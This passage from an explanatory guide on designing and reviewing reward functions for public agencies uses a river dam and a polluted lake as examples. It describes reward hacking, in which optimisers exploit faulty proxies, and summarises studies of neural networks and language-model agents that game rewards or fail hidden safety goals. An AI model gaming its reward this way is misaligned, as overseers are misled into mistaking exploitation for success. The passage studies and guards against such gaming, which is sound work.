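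The plan's reliance on one forecast explains its failure more convincingly than utility-based planning itself, which Singh and colleagues blame. If the modellers had given all nine distributions equal probability, the expected utility would have included the 30,000 collapses, and the best plan would probably have polluted less. The study also understates the uncertainty, because it varied only the inflow and kept the lake's own behaviour fixed. Its plans were fixed schedules too, whereas a real town would revise its plan as it measured the water. *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management* (Quinn, Reed and Keller, 2017) later took the method that water engineers used on the Nile and applied it to this lake.

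*Robustness* in the lake study is the share of scenarios in which a plan meets a minimum standard on every chosen measure. The analyst can apply this idea to the dam without any probabilities. Policy B leaves 50 thousand fish, which is safe if the population collapses below 40 thousand but not if it collapses below 55 thousand. Policy A is safe in both cases. If biologists can't rule out the higher figure, the town should know that choosing B risks a collapse. The town also can't assume that a plan similar to a robust one is robust, since the plans closest to the compromise in the lake study did much worse.

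### Looking for gaming in the best policies

A reward can pass all these checks and still have a fault that appears only when a program searches hard for high scores. Suppose the dam's fish count comes from a counter at one point on the river. A program might learn to time water releases so that more fish swim past the counter, without increasing the number of fish in the river. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or gaming, although the program is only maximising the reward it was given.

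To find such faults, the analyst should optimise for the full reward and for each attribute alone, then show people the resulting histories. If a behaviour looks wrong, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the history just enough to remove it and recalculating the return. If the return falls, the reward was encouraging the behaviour.

The tests should include hard conditions. In a study of 30 experts by Booth and colleagues, 83 per cent of the rewards worked when food and water lay in neighbouring corners of the grid, but only 47 per cent worked when they lay in opposite corners. One expert gave 1 point for each step without hunger or thirst and 0.3 for each step hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink for ever. Booth and colleagues also trained programs on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the results. When they changed the discount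 factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07. These results come from one toy problem, but they are a reason to repeat the tests whenever the algorithm or its settings change.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as a program gets better at optimising a faulty reward. They wrote nine such rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game, then trained neural networks of different sizes on them. With five of the rewards, larger networks scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one, and in four of those cases the change was sudden. One traffic reward used average speed in place of commuting time. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip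 road for good, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. In most cases the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a strong correlation in ordinary conditions does not rule out this kind of failure.

The insulin case is more debatable. The larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the researchers counted this as a failure only because they took the patient's costs as the true objective. A patient with good insurance might prefer the lower health risk.

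Recent results with language models are mixed on whether more capable systems game their rewards more. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models earned high visible rewards in simple grid worlds while doing worse on hidden safety goals, without any training on the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that gaming appeared only above a certain scale in its coding tasks. But in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more than 86 per cent of the tasks and never gamed one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate of gaming, at 13.9 per cent of tasks. DeepSeek made it by training its V3 model further with reinforcement learning, and V3 gamed only 0.6 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats that comparison as suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale. How developers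 train a model seems to matter as well as how capable it is, so an agency has to test the system it will use.

People can sometimes repair a faulty reward without starting again. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the reward, have someone compare its runs with those of a safe reference policy, such as the one already in use, learn a correction to add to the reward, and repeat the cycle. Where the person's answers contradict the reward, the correction mainly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour, and where they agree with it, the correction changes the reward as little as possible. On a set of simulations from Pan and colleagues' study, this method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the answers in these tests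 came from a known true reward, not from people. Real people would have to notice that the policy was gaming the reward, which is hard if the gaming looks like success.

### When rough weights are good enough

The faults in Pan and colleagues' nine rewards suggest where to spend effort.

| Fault | Rewards tested | Rewards where the true score fell in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right measures | 4 | 1 |
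| Wrong or missing measures | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, but only part of the road network | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases can't establish a rule, especially since the researchers chose how wrong to make each weight. Longer training also exposed a problem with one of the three sets of weights that had seemed harmless. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a program that optimises the right measures with slightly wrong weights usually makes slightly wrong trade-offs, while nothing limits the damage to something the reward leaves out.

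Rough weights are good enough when the same policy ranks first under every set of weights that people find plausible, or when the policies that could rank first have similar effects on everyone. They are also enough to remove bad options from a long list. In these cases, the analyst's time is better spent looking for missing objectives and poor proxies.

The weights are not good enough when a small change in them switches the recommendation between very different policies, such as A and C, or when a mistake is irreversible. Answers from people who ignored the ranges also need extra care, because the error may be larger than the test allows for. Weights inferred from past decisions also need a test on options that nobody has tried, where they are least reliable.

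### Terms for review

Before an agency adopts a reward, it should decide which events would trigger a review and who can suspend the model during that review. Otherwise people may demand a review only when they dislike the model's advice. The triggering event should determine which part of the model the agency re-examines.

| Event at the dam | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| Fish numbers differ from the forecast | The transition function, but not the weights |
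| The river leaves the range that people considered, or a new option such as a fish ladder appears | The ranges, value curves and weights |
| The fish count rises while anglers' catches fall | The fish count as a proxy |
| The modellers change the algorithm or use much more computing power | The search for gaming |
| Officials repeatedly reject the advice | Their reasons first, then the reward or the forecasts |

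The last row would have applied in Delaware Bay, where the Board kept refusing a female harvest. For the third row, the agency must measure something the reward does not use, because a program can't raise its score by manipulating a number that doesn't affect it.

Values can also change without any event to alert the agency, so it needs a fixed date for asking people again. It can compare the new answers with the old ones if people rank some of the original histories again. If answers change far more often than they did when people answered the same questions twice in the first survey, people's values or their beliefs about the river have probably changed. If the agency surveys different residents, it should check whether the town has changed or only the sample.

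These checks require a full record of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten publications on driving, and only one described all four. For a public decision, the record should also include the questions people answered, the answers the analyst set aside, and every later change to the reward and the reason for it.
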